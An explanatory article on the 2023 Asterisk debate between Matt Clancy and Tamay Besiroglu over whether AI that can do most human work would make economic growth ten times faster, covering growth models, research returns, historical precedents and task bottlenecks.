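# The Clancy–Besiroglu debate on AI and explosive economic growth

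## What did Clancy and Besiroglu disagree about?

In June 2023 the magazine Asterisk published a written debate between Matt Clancy, an economist, and Tamay Besiroglu, who researches the economics of computing. They debated how economic growth would change if artificial intelligence (AI) could do most or all of the work that people now do. Besiroglu thought growth would probably rise to at least ten times its average rate over the past century. Clancy expected growth to pick up, but thought a tenfold rise unlikely.

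Some fairly mainstream models of economic growth imply a huge acceleration if AI can do any mental work a person can do, as Clancy pointed out in *Does Advanced AI Lead to 10x Faster Economic Growth?*, the newsletter in which he announced the debate. He and Besiroglu disagreed about how far to believe those models. Many people who work on AI share Besiroglu's expectation of drastic change, and many economists share Clancy's caution. *The Great Inflection?*, by Clancy and Besiroglu, cites a survey of economic experts in which only 20% believed that the AI of the next ten years would affect growth more than the internet had, while 61% were uncertain. However, the survey covered a much weaker technology than the AI in the debate.

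### How they wrote it

Clancy was then a research fellow at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He also wrote New Things Under the Sun, a continually updated review of academic research on innovation. Besiroglu was a research scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and associate director of Epoch (later Epoch AI), a research institute that tracks trends in AI. He had co-founded Epoch in 2022.

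Clara Collier, Asterisk's editor-in-chief, invited Clancy and Besiroglu to write about the likelihood of explosive growth for the magazine's third issue. They debated it in a shared Google document in the spring of 2023, and Clancy called this a debate "in slow motion". Each had time to think over the other's points, so the figures in the text are more considered than live remarks would be. They later recorded the dialogue as a podcast for New Things Under the Sun, each performing his own part for about an hour, and then talked for another forty minutes about policy, the prospects for extremely capable AI and how their own views had changed.

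### What tenfold growth would mean

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of what an economy produces in a year. Dividing it by the population gives GDP per capita, a rough measure of average income. The growth rate is the percentage by which GDP per capita rises in a year. Growth compounds because each year's increase applies to a larger sum than the last. At 2% a year, an income of $100 becomes $102 after one year and $104.04 after two. After n years at a growth rate g, income has multiplied by (1 + g)^n.

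GDP per capita grew by roughly 2% a year during the twentieth century, enough to double income every 35 years. Besiroglu defined explosive growth as growth of at least ten times the past century's annual rate, lasting at least a decade. Clancy translated this into 20% a year for ten years. That would multiply income by about 6.2, close to the factor of 5.9 that 90 years of 2% growth would produce. Clancy illustrated 90 years of progress with the change from covered wagons to rockets.

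World GDP per capita is around $10,000 a year. Ten years of 2% growth would raise it to about $12,200, and ten years of 20% growth to about $62,000.

Clancy ended the debate by proposing that the two meet again once GDP per capita had tripled, "whether that takes a few years or a few decades". The time to triple is the logarithm of 3 divided by the logarithm of (1 + g), and it varies enormously across the rates under discussion:

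| Annual growth | Income after ten years, as a multiple | Years to double | Years to triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.2 | 35 | 55 |
| 5% | 1.6 | 14 | 22 |
| 10% | 2.6 | 7 | 12 |
| 20% | 6.2 | 4 | 6 |
| 30% | 13.8 | 3 | 4 |

The reunion might not settle the argument, because very different growth paths can triple income in about the same time. Twenty years at 2% followed by four years at 20% would take 24 years, and steady growth of 5% would take nearly as long. Only the first path ends in what may be the start of explosive growth. Clancy and Besiroglu would have to look at the growth rate when they met, and perhaps wait some years longer to see whether it lasted.

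### What kind of AI they had in mind

Besiroglu asked Clancy to assume, for the debate, AI that can perform most or all of the tasks people perform, including running companies, designing and carrying out experiments, directing films and doing original philosophy. He acknowledged that this was far beyond GPT-4, the leading language model of the time. Citing forecasting reports and surveys of experts, he thought it about 80% likely that AI matching people in both generality and capability would arrive this century. Clancy gave no estimate of his own, and they didn't pursue the question further.

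Clancy and Besiroglu did not settle whether the premise means AI that can do "most" tasks or "all" of them, or whether it covers physical work. The gap between "most" and "all" matters economically because the few tasks left over may hold back the rest. On physical work, Besiroglu's opening examples are largely mental tasks, and Clancy's newsletter describes AI that can do every kind of mental work. Later in the exchange, Clancy remarks that capable robots are "not a given", and Besiroglu allows that physical tasks might be hard to automate. Several of Clancy's objections apply if the premise means software alone, but not if it includes cheap, dexterous robots. Some of the difference between their forecasts may come from this ambiguity.

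### The odds each man gave

Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65%, on the condition that AI automates the vast majority of human tasks. Combined with his 80% for the arrival of such AI, that gives roughly 52% for both together. (The product is only approximate, because AI that arrived late in the century might not speed up growth until the next one.)

Clancy, on the same condition, put the probability of explosive growth at 10% to 20%, "depending on how I'm feeling". He added that most of this probability was for growth near the low end of the explosive range, around 20% a year for a decade, and he gave much less weight to anything faster.

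By the end of the debate, Besiroglu had softened his position somewhat. He listed obstacles that the two had hardly discussed, such as delays in investment and the difficulty of making AI systems do what people intend, and concluded that extreme confidence in either direction was a mistake. He suggested that a probability between 25% and 75% struck a reasonable balance. His own estimate of 65% falls within that range, while Clancy's upper figure of 20% is five percentage points below it.

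### Common ground and the point of division

Clancy and Besiroglu both expected advanced AI to raise growth. They accepted that new ideas drive growth in the long run and that AI, unlike earlier machines, can produce them. Clancy granted that growth had sped up greatly in the past, and that a few Asian economies had grown at double-digit rates while they adopted technology already in use elsewhere. Both also thought that explosive growth most likely requires either that automation move much faster than it has, or that machines take over every task so that nothing has to wait for people.

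Besiroglu thought at least one of these conditions would probably hold. Money can buy more computer chips far faster than a human population can grow, and he argued that an economy whose workers are AI systems could reinvest its output in making more workers. Clancy replied that growth had stayed steady through a century of automation, and that the tasks humans still do limit the value of the automated ones. He also said that "a billion little bottlenecks" would slow AI's spread from one industry to the next.

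Their underlying disagreement was about evidence. Clancy worried that simplifications that are harmless under ordinary conditions may make economic models badly wrong when growth is ten times faster. He would trust the models to predict the direction of change, but not much more. Besiroglu answered that growth has accelerated by about this much before, so the prediction deserves to be examined on its merits even without a fully reliable model of AI's effects.

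Clancy closed by connecting his doubt about models with a doubt about how much intelligence can achieve. If reasoning were strong enough to forecast a world far outside anyone's experience, he wrote, then a technology with vastly more of it could remake that world. If reasoning is not that powerful, AI may change things more slowly than its admirers and critics expect. The argument has more force against people who expect a few brilliant systems to think their way past every obstacle than against Besiroglu, whose case depends mainly on the number of workers AI could add. The launch statement of a company he helped found in 2025 attributed most of AI's value to ordinary labour rather than to "geniuses in a data center".

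### Where they have stood since

Besiroglu returned to the subject within months, in a long review of the arguments written with Ege Erdil, a colleague at Epoch. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) set the threshold at 30% a year and applied it to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The change from 20% is smaller than it appears, because growth in total output includes population growth as well as the rise in output per person. Total output in the advanced economies grows by about 3% a year, and ten times that is 30%.

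Their definition is also more lenient about duration. It requires gross world product to exceed 130% of its previous peak, which could happen in a single year, whereas the debate's definition requires a decade of 20% growth. One year of 30% growth makes the world 1.3 times as rich, while ten years at 20% make it about six times as rich. Probabilities under the two definitions are therefore not directly comparable.

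Erdil and Besiroglu give a probability of about 50%, but for two different claims. In their introduction, it is the chance that widespread automation and explosive growth both happen this century. In their conclusion, it is the chance of explosive growth once AI can do nearly all tasks. Besiroglu had hardly moved from the 52% implied by his debate figures if the 50% refers to the first claim, but had come down from 65% if it refers to the second. They also call any probability below 20%, given such AI, "unreasonably low", and Clancy's range of 10% to 20% is almost entirely below that threshold. Open Philanthropy, Clancy's employer, helped fund the paper.

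In a September 2024 interview on Hear This Idea, *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, Besiroglu again described explosive growth as roughly ten times the rate of the leading economies. His host explained this as the world economy doubling every five years or less. Doubling in five years requires only about 15% annual growth, so even sympathetic accounts of explosive growth differ by a factor of two in the growth rate they use.

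Clancy discussed the debate in 2024 with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. He repeated his estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of explosive growth, and described it as an odd middle position between the enthusiasts and the firm sceptics. He said that growth of 5% a year would already astonish him. At that rate, the world would be changing two and a half times as fast as the one he grew up in, and average income would triple in about 22 years. He found growth of 20% hard to believe, but 10% was easier to accept because the most successful Asian economies had reached it.

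Clancy had also shifted a little in both directions. Estimates of growth between about 1200 and 1600 made him more confident in his original view. Economies in that period grew at the pace of the Industrial Revolution roughly a third of the time, but later reversals cancelled the gains. To Clancy, the Industrial Revolution made such growth last, which is a less dramatic change than the leap that explosive growth would require, to rates that hardly any country has known. The progress of language models made him less confident, though he was unsure how much it bore on explosive growth. He said he was glad that summarising research was no longer his full-time job, because AI seemed likely to automate it soon. He found it very plausible that machines would eventually do most work, and doubted only that explosive growth would follow.

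In April 2025 Besiroglu left Epoch AI to found Mechanize with Erdil and Matthew Barnett, another former Epoch researcher. The company builds simulated workplaces, tests and training data that AI developers can use to teach their systems to do whole jobs. In *Mechanize, Inc*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) said its purpose was to fully automate the economy, called explosive growth the likely result, and described the world's wages, about $60 trillion a year, as the potential market. Fortune reported angry reactions to the move, including from Holly Elmore, head of the campaign group PauseAI US, who called Besiroglu a traitor.

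That same month Besiroglu and Erdil told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, an investor in Mechanize, that they expected growth above 30% a year once AI could flexibly replace human workers. They did not expect this soon. Erdil guessed that AI able to do literally everything a remote worker does would arrive around 2045, and Besiroglu guessed about five years earlier. These views suggest that someone can believe strongly in explosive growth and still expect the AI that would cause it to take a long time, so it made sense to separate the two questions in the 2023 debate.

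By October 2025, Besiroglu and his co-founders were arguing that AI agents able to replace human labour entirely will "inevitably" be created, and that people can choose only whether to hasten their arrival (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025, *The future of AI is already written*). In 2023 Besiroglu had given a similar development an 80% chance within the century. The essay sets no such deadline for this claim, which by itself doesn't establish how fast an automated economy would grow.

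Mechanize earns more if AI developers and investors believe that full automation is coming and will be immensely valuable. This commercial interest cannot explain Besiroglu's original view, because he gave his 65% estimate almost two years before the company existed. But it is a reason to give his growing certainty since then less weight as independent evidence.

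## Why would AI speed up growth when electricity and computers did not?

Early in the debate, Clancy asked why AI would speed up growth when earlier technologies had not. Electricity, industrial chemistry and computers had each remade the material world, he said, yet growth in the United States had stayed near 2% a year for more than a century. Besiroglu replied that none of these technologies could substitute for human labour in general. An economy can buy more power stations or computers, but it has had no comparable way to get more workers. If investment in AI can supply that labour, he argued, growth should start accelerating again, as it did for much of history.

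### People, ideas and the loop between them

His argument begins with the economist Paul Romer's observation that using an idea does not use it up. The more people share a building, the less space each of them has, but any number of people can use the chain rule in calculus at once. If an economy doubled its workers, machines and buildings, it could double output by running a second copy of everything it already does. It would also have twice as many people looking for new ideas, and each idea they found would make both copies more productive. Output would therefore more than double, which economists call increasing returns to scale.

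Through most of history, output also limited the size of the population. Better farming fed more people, more people had more ideas, and those ideas raised output again. The economist Michael Kremer argued for this loop in 1993, using population estimates going back a million years. In such a loop, each doubling comes sooner than the last. If the first takes 1,000 years, the next 500, the next 250 and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into 2,000 years, and the population becomes infinite on a definite date. In 1960, the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues projected world population this way and jokingly gave the date as Friday 13 November 2026, as David Roodman recounted in a 2020 essay for Open Philanthropy. The population growth rate instead peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by the time Roodman wrote.

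The loop broke when people began having fewer children than they could feed. Extra output then raised living standards instead of the population. The blogger Scott Alexander explained why machines did not restore the loop in *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019), an essay that credits most of its good ideas to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. A tractor can replace many farmhands, but "tractors can't invent things". Industrial countries could send more people to college and into research, but they could not turn money into new researchers without limit. With AI, they could do so by building more computers.

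This account is based on what economists call the semi-endogenous growth model. In this model, growth comes from new ideas, which get harder to find, so lasting growth needs ever more researchers. Besiroglu said that, on this theory, growth levelled off in the twentieth century because human populations cannot grow by more than a few per cent a year.

### When growth accelerates

Erdil and Besiroglu reduced the argument to two equations. The first describes output:

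Y = A·K^β

Y is output, and A is productivity, which rises as ideas accumulate. K is every input that investment can increase. Once AI can replace workers, K includes the workforce as well as machines and buildings. The exponent β measures how strongly output responds to K alone. If β is 1, doubling K doubles output. If land, energy or some other input cannot grow as fast as K, β is below 1.

The second equation describes research:

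growth rate of A ∝ A^(−φ)·I^λ

Here I is research effort, and ∝ means "is proportional to". λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress at a given moment, and φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as A rises. Suppose research effort doubles and stays there. Productivity grows faster at first, but each advance makes the next one harder, and growth returns to its old pace once A has risen by a factor of 2^(λ/φ). The ratio λ/φ is the returns to R&D.

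Doubling all the inputs, including research effort, multiplies output by 2^(β + λ/φ). If that exponent is greater than 1, output more than doubles. The economy then has proportionally more to reinvest than in the previous round, so growth accelerates.

Erdil and Besiroglu used 0.32 for the returns to R&D, an estimate for the US economy by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). At β = 1, doubling the inputs multiplies output by 2^1.32, or about 2.5. At β = 0.68, the exponents add up to 1, so output doubles and growth stays steady. Below that, growth slows. Erdil and Besiroglu think the true β is well above 0.68, at least for now. They note that only about 1.5% of the world's habitable land is built up, and that sunlight brings the Earth around a thousand times the energy people use.

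### How well does anyone know the returns to research?

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), which Besiroglu himself co-wrote, casts doubt on the 0.32 figure. It reanalyzed the data that Bloom and colleagues had used, which compare US productivity from 1948 to 2014 with an estimate of the number of researchers. Productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 0.27, and a fuller statistical model gave about 0.25. At 0.25, growth accelerates only if β exceeds 0.75.

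A more basic problem is that the two series rise almost in parallel. Their correlation is 0.974, so 67 years of data are about as useful as three independent observations for separating the effect of research effort from the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that λ is zero, which would mean that this measure of research effort has no effect on productivity. They concluded that anyone who believes more researchers have driven American growth must believe it for other reasons. There may well be good reasons, since it would be strange if research contributed nothing, but there is little evidence for the specific number in the growth condition.

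Erdil and colleagues found better evidence in a much narrower field. Stockfish is an open-source chess program that volunteers have improved continually since 2013. They measured output by how much less computing the program needed to reach a given playing strength, and research effort by the number of tests contributors ran each day on the project's shared platform. They estimated returns of 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15, so doubling the effort would eventually make the program about 1.8 times as efficient. Simply dividing the growth rate of output by that of effort would have given 2.4, almost three times as much, so studies that use this shortcut may be unreliable.

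For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues' central estimates ranged from about 1.1 for linear programming (a common optimisation method) to about 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Their estimate for computer vision was 1.4. The ranges around these estimates are wide because each relies on a single long-run rate of progress and a count of authors publishing in the field. The range for linear programming is 0.25 to 3.1. *GATE* (2025), a later economic model of AI automation, uses returns of 1.25 for software, but that figure comes from the same work, so it does not independently confirm the estimates.

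A value of 1 matters for software because AI systems that do research are themselves software, so making them twice as efficient is like running twice as many on the same chips. If returns exceed 1, software progress could accelerate without new hardware. AI might then improve very quickly, but this would not directly make factories, hospitals or building firms more productive, and estimates of returns for the whole economy are far lower.

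Economists also disagree about what the falling productivity of research means. Kremer's data for the distant past show no sign of ideas getting harder to find, whereas Bloom and colleagues found that research effort must grow about three times as fast as productivity. Phil Trammell, an economist at Stanford, said on Epoch AI's podcast that he once took this difference as a sign that returns worsen over time and will keep worsening. He now doubts the comparison, because ancient growth mostly meant more people living at the same standard, while modern growth means new and better goods.

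Trammell also described a recent paper by James Bessen and a co-author, who argue that ideas have not become harder to find over the past century. They say companies increasingly spend on research that takes business from earlier inventions and adds little to total output. If they are right, a huge increase in AI researchers might produce many more inventions but add little to growth.

### Growth from digital workers alone

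Even if 0.32 is correct, the loop between output and ideas speeds up growth slowly. With β = 1, Erdil and Besiroglu's equations imply that the growth rate rises with roughly the 0.24 power of output. An economy ten times as large would grow about 75% faster. For growth to be ten times as fast, the economy would have to become more than ten thousand times as large. To reach 20% a year within decades, growth would have to jump when investment first starts to buy workers.

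Erdil and Besiroglu's second argument concerns that jump, and it assumes no new ideas. Output depends on labour and capital, and doubling both simply doubles it. If the economy invests a share s of its output, and each additional digital worker costs c dollars, the growth rate is approximately:

g ≈ 1,262·s·c^(−0.7)

They chose the constant to match the output, workforce and capital stock of the United States in 2019. They put c at about $15,000 per worker, based on the price of AI chips and a rough estimate that the human brain performs 10^15 calculations a second. With a savings rate of 20%, roughly what Western countries have saved, growth comes to 30% a year.

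The result depends heavily on the cost. Some estimates for the brain are ten times higher, which would raise c to $150,000 and cut growth to 6%. The $15,000 also looks more like a yearly cost than a purchase price, because the calculation behind it spreads the price of a chip and its electricity over three years. A digital worker would cost about $40,000 over those three years, and 30% growth would then require a savings rate of nearly 40%. The equation also omits depreciation. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that if chips and other capital lost 30% of their value each year, the required savings rate would double. The cost also excludes robot bodies, and an industrial welding robot costs around $100,000.

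However, they expected the price of computing to halve every two and a half years, which would cut the cost of a digital worker to one-sixteenth after a decade. That would more than make up for an estimate of the brain's computing power that was ten times too low. The argument is therefore stronger if capable AI arrives later, though a rush to buy chips could weaken it by driving up their price.

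A harder objection is that adding workers does not necessarily make anyone richer. If the world's population doubled and output doubled with it, average income would stay the same. Digital workers would raise human incomes only if each person consumed far more, and without new technology that would mean more of what already exists. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that this objection has some force, but they answer that the rich already consume many times more than the average person, so consumption could grow a lot before anyone needs to invent new products.

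### Was growth already accelerating?

Besiroglu also considered a tenfold acceleration in growth "something of a historical norm", because farming societies probably grew much faster than the hunter-gatherers before them, and industrial societies grew much faster again. Clancy noted that economists don't usually attribute these accelerations to a sudden influx of intelligence.

When the debate came out, Alexander complained in "Through a Glass Darkly" (*Asterisk Magazine*) that Clancy and Besiroglu had given this history too little weight. Until around 1960, he wrote, growth had been heading towards a singularity in the 2020s. He argued that the question was therefore whether AI would restore an old trend, and that readers should not treat explosive growth as bizarre and unprecedented.

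Roodman's essay for Open Philanthropy tests this claim with the most careful statistics. He fitted a model with random shocks to estimates of gross world product from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Growth clearly tended to speed up as the economy got larger, and the best-fitting model projected infinite output in about 2047, give or take 16 years. Roodman took this impossible forecast as a sign of instability, not a prediction. His model also fitted the modern period badly. When he gave it only the data up to each date, it underestimated growth through the nineteenth century and overestimated it from 1990 onwards.

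The early figures are very rough. Roodman's series begins with an economy of $1.6 billion, which is 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400. Estimates of output before 1800 mostly reflect estimates of population, and many researchers take their population figures from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Guinnane (2023), writing in the *Journal of Economic History*, called many of the atlas's estimates little more than guesses. McEvedy and Jones often inferred a region's population from their view of its economy, so using the figures to show that population and economy grew together is partly circular. Guinnane judged statistical results based on the atlas to be unreliable.

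Ben Garfinkel raised similar doubts in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, his long 2020 review of premodern growth. He tested Kremer's finding that the growth rate had been proportional to the size of the economy, and rejected it. In the online discussion of the review, he said it was more likely that each era had its own messy growth pattern, with a rough upper limit. Roodman replied that the growth rate need not be proportional to output for output to explode, as long as it rises with output at all. But he found it quite plausible that growth had accelerated in separate bursts, and gave significant weight to the possibility that the bursts are over.

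Alexander's date of 1960 is for the world as a whole. He writes that Britain had left the accelerating path by about 1900, and US output per person has grown at a steady rate for more than a century. Explosive growth would therefore end a long period of steady growth in the countries most likely to build advanced AI. History makes a large acceleration conceivable, but the evidence is too poor to show that one is overdue.

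Erdil and Besiroglu read the same record cautiously. Growth has sped up about 30-fold since the agricultural era, with one major obstacle in that time, the limit on population growth. From this they estimated a roughly 40% chance that a new obstacle would appear before growth could speed up another tenfold. They lowered the estimate after looking at specific candidates such as land and energy.

### Countries that already have the blueprints

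Besiroglu's most recent precedent was the double-digit growth of China, Hong Kong, Singapore and South Korea. Clancy used the same countries to argue the opposite in his 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours. He imagined 100 billion digital scientists delivering the blueprints for everything people would otherwise invent over the next 50 years, and asked whether a country could build it all and advance 50 years in a single year.

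Clancy said that many countries are already about 50 years behind the United States in the technology they widely use. Their position is easier than that of a country with blueprints from the future. They can buy machines that already exist, borrow abroad to pay for them, and skip intermediate steps, as many did by adopting mobile phones without first building landline networks. Yet most don't catch up quickly, more because of incentives and other frictions than missing knowledge. The fastest-growing countries have grown about 10% a year, and perhaps 15% in a single year. Growth of 20% is very rare, and Clancy said it almost always happens in small countries that discover natural resources.

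Income growing at 2% a year multiplies by about 2.7 in fifty years. A country fifty years behind the leader would therefore need about 13 years to catch up, even if it grew at 10% a year while the leader kept growing at 2%.

Erdil and Besiroglu read the Chinese figures more hopefully. They argue that if China could grow 15% in one year with human workers, 30% does not seem out of reach for an economy in which AI also helps to build the factories. Clancy's comparison with catching-up countries has a gap, because none of them could buy workers. South Korea could import machines and designs, but it could not double its workforce in a year. The comparison is strong evidence that many new inventions alone would not produce explosive growth, but weaker evidence against Besiroglu's claim about labour. A digital workforce would still need buildings, power supplies and customers, though, and no catching-up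 country has increased those by 20% a year for long.

Clancy gave a second example from the history of economics. In the mid-twentieth century, Robert Solow and others built early growth models in which capital earns more where it is scarce. The models implied that investment would pour into poor countries, which would rapidly catch up with rich ones. A sceptic could have objected that many small frictions would get in the way, and a believer could have answered that the enormous gap in capital would overwhelm them. The sceptic would have been right, since only a few countries grew fast. Clancy sees the believer's argument in the claim that AI labour will be too plentiful for frictions to matter.

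### How far to trust the models

These failed forecasts lend some support to Clancy's worry about the simplifications in growth models. Trammell described one such simplification on the Epoch AI podcast. In the standard research equation, a large enough surge in researchers can produce progress at any speed. In reality, he said, an assembly line can improve only so much in five minutes, however many engineers work on it. He added that the equation could also underestimate progress because of what it leaves out. For example, human researchers are slow to share what they know, and AI systems that pooled their knowledge might make research less wasteful than the equation suggests.

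Trammell also thinks debates about AI rely too heavily on one kind of model. In another kind, called Schumpeterian after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, companies innovate only if they expect to profit for a while before a rival overtakes them. If inventions come too fast, companies can't earn back the cost of making them, and this limits growth in a way that adding researchers would not fix. Trammell still considers the semi-endogenous model closer to the truth if he has to choose.

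In the debate, Besiroglu defended the prediction of explosive growth by pointing to past accelerations. He and Erdil later added that such growth appears in many different models, with and without increasing returns, and with and without new ideas. They also used this to answer Clancy's point about earlier technologies. They wrote that fusion power would be valuable, but that no standard model predicts it would make growth explode, whereas nearly all of them allow this for AI that can replace workers cheaply.

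The models' agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they share their most important assumption, and an error in it would affect them all. Each model assumes that digital workers can fully substitute for human ones and that investment can produce as many of them as the economy can afford.

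## Can growth explode while some tasks still need people?

If AI can do most work but not all of it, the tasks that still need people may limit growth. Clancy expected these tasks to keep growth near its usual pace. Besiroglu thought growth could still explode, at least for a while, because digital workers would be so plentiful in all the other tasks.

### Clancy's model of invention

Clancy took his argument from the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, who wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2018) that growth may be limited by "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

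In the simple version in Clancy and Besiroglu's debate, new technology requires an enormous number of tasks, all of them necessary, from developing theories to manufacturing and distributing the result. Suppose machines take over half the tasks and finish them instantly. If the people who used to do them stop working, the whole process is no faster, because the other half take as long as before. If those people instead retrain and join the remaining tasks, each task has twice as many workers and takes half the time.

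The model can also produce a century of steady growth. Clancy assumed that each task needs 1% more hours every year, because ideas get harder to find. If machines also take over 1% of the tasks each year, the people freed from those tasks can supply the extra hours, and growth stays at 2%.

In 2024 Clancy told 80,000 Hours about three ways to break this balance. The first is to concentrate AI effort on tasks that machines can already do. If a thousand times as many digital minds did those tasks well enough that each invention needed only a tenth of the human work, invention would go ten times as fast. The second is a surge in automation. If machines suddenly took over 90% of the tasks, ten times as many people could work on each of the others. The third is full automation. Clancy imagined robot factories that each produce 20% more robots than the one before, while each invention takes only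 10% more effort than the last. The supply of robots would then grow faster than the effort needed for each invention.

Clancy thought the history of computing already showed what happens when effort is concentrated on automated tasks. Computing power grew enormously as the number of transistors on a chip doubled regularly, a pattern known as Moore's law, but economic growth did not noticeably rise. He concluded that extra computing does little to reduce the need for whatever only people can do. For example, Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers can invert matrices at great speed, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. In a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Jones adds that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s,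 yet its user is not 100 million times more productive.

This is good evidence about tasks that machines already do, but much weaker evidence about a technology that takes over new tasks quickly. It also doesn't show what growth would have been without computers. In a May 2026 talk, Jones suggested that electricity, semiconductors and the internet may have kept growth from slowing.

### How much partial automation could add

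Besiroglu agreed that tasks still needing people would hold output back, but thought Clancy exaggerated how much. If AI automated 75% of tasks, he said, ten times as many digital workers might match the effect of doubling all human inputs, and investment in chips could supply at least that many. A sceptic would therefore have to show that AI cannot do a large share of tasks, perhaps 25% or more, or that automation will take around a century.

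Erdil and Besiroglu later put this argument into a formula. They start with an economy in which output depends on every task:

Y = A·(average of I^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

Y is again output and A is productivity, but I is now the amount of input, such as labour, that goes into a task. The number ρ is negative, and the further below zero it is, the more strongly tasks limit one another. Economists usually report the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), instead of ρ.

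Before automation, output is highest when every task gets the same input, which makes Y equal to A·I. Now suppose that machines supply almost unlimited input to all tasks except a share f. A huge number raised to a negative power is almost zero, so the automated tasks drop out of the average. The original inputs move to the remaining tasks, and each of these gets I/f. Output becomes A·(f·(I/f)^ρ)^(1/ρ). Dividing that by A·I gives the factor by which output has risen:

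f^((1−ρ)/ρ)

Part of this gain comes from concentrating people on fewer tasks, which multiplies output by 1/f. The rest comes from the abundance of what the machines produce, which multiplies output by a further f^(1/ρ). If people must still do 10% of tasks (f = 0.1) and ρ is −1, both factors are 10 and output rises 100-fold. If people must do 25% and ρ is −2, the factors are 4 and 2, and output rises eightfold.

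As ρ falls towards minus infinity, the abundance stops helping and only the factor 1/f remains. With half the tasks automated, this factor is two, as in Clancy's example. His model is therefore the extreme case, in which more of one task cannot make up for less of another at all.

The two models also measure different things. The formula gives a one-time rise in output (a level effect), so the impact on growth depends on how long the rise takes. An eightfold rise is 23% a year if it happens over ten years, but only 4% a year over fifty. Clancy's model is about the pace of invention. Automating 90% of research tasks at once would raise growth from 2% to 20%, but the pace would then fade as ideas got harder to find. If each year's worth of progress makes the tasks 1% harder, the first decade would produce about 70 years' worth of progress, or average growth of about 15% a year. AI could automate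 both research and production, in which case the economy would get both effects.

Besiroglu's claim about ten times the digital workers requires a particular value of ρ. If nobody changes jobs and ρ is −2, ten times the input on 75% of tasks almost exactly doubles output. If ρ is −3, no number of digital workers could double output unless people also moved to the remaining tasks.

Erdil and Besiroglu considered this argument weaker than their others. Machine input is limited, and they estimated that all the world's computing hardware at the time could run at most 100 million simulated workers. They also had no good evidence for f and saw no obvious reason for it to be below 25%.

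### How strongly tasks limit one another

Erdil and Besiroglu chose ρ using a study of the US economy that found elasticities of 0.45 to 0.87 between capital and labour. These correspond to values of ρ from −1.2 to −0.14, so they considered anything below −2 probably too pessimistic.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3, or a ρ of about −2.3. They argue that estimates for capital and labour are too high for this purpose. When machines get cheaper, companies use more of them in tasks that are already automated and also automate new tasks, so machines and people look easier to substitute for each other than tasks are. Jones and Tonetti also cite a review of many studies with an estimate of 0.3 even for capital and labour, although two recent papers put it between 0.4 and 0.7.

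The table uses the formula to calculate the rise in output for each elasticity, and the longest that rise could take if output grew at least 20% a year.

| Elasticity of substitution | Rise in output if people still do 25% of tasks | Longest time at 20% a year | Rise in output if people still do 10% | Longest time at 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Clancy's example) | 4-fold | 8 years | 10-fold | 13 years |
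| 0.3 | 7-fold | 11 years | 27-fold | 18 years |
| 0.5 | 16-fold | 15 years | 100-fold | 25 years |
| 0.7 | 100-fold | 25 years | 2,200-fold | 42 years |

A fourfold rise falls short of the 6.2-fold rise that the debate's definition requires, and a sevenfold rise only just reaches it. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that explosive growth might well not happen if people still do 25% of tasks and the elasticity is about a third. They thought such a case could arise if AI systems were too unreliable to work without human supervision. In most other cases, the outcome depends on whether automation takes one decade or several.

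### How fast automation would come

Besiroglu expected automation to spread quickly. He said the computation used to train AI systems had doubled every six months for a decade and had grown about 100-million-fold. These figures don't match, because twenty doublings multiply a quantity by only about a million, and a 100-million-fold rise in ten years would need a doubling every four and a half months. Either rate is very fast, though, and Besiroglu concluded that the computing power to automate 90% of tasks would arrive no more than a few decades after the power to automate the first 20%. Clancy replied that the 100-million-fold increase had not yet accelerated economic growth.

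Besiroglu also relied on a report by Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, about how quickly AI might go from limited to full automation. Erdil and Besiroglu write that the widest plausible gap suggested in such studies was a factor of ten billion in training computation. If training computation doubled every six months, AI developers would cross that gap in about 17 years. Erdil and Besiroglu allowed for slower progress and put the longest likely transition at 30 to 40 years. Such estimates depend on judgements about how much computation each kind of task needs, which nobody can check until the tasks are automated.

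They added that a slow transition might only postpone the explosion, because the last tasks to be automated are worth the most. If machines take over 1% of today's tasks every year and ρ is −1, automation adds about 2% a year to output at first, 4% when people still do half the tasks, and 20% when they do a tenth. On this view, severe bottlenecks make the final burst of growth larger.

Automating 1% of tasks a year produces steady growth in Clancy's case but an explosion here, because the 1% is measured differently. Here it is 1% of the original tasks, so each year's automation removes a larger share of what is left, and every task is automated within a century. Clancy's 1% is of the *remaining* tasks, which leaves 37% of the original tasks after a century and never reaches zero, so growth doesn't accelerate.

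Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33% of tasks in American business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. Machines therefore took over roughly 1.7% of the tasks still left to people each year, and that rate shows no clear trend. This is the pattern Clancy's argument requires. However, the estimates come from asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks had been automated and when, a step that Jones and Tonetti call "heroic".

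### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". From the same data, they calculate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no new tasks, 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. This supports Clancy's reading of Moore's law, since better machines add little to growth if they only do the same tasks. It also supports Besiroglu's view that growth depends on machines taking over new tasks.

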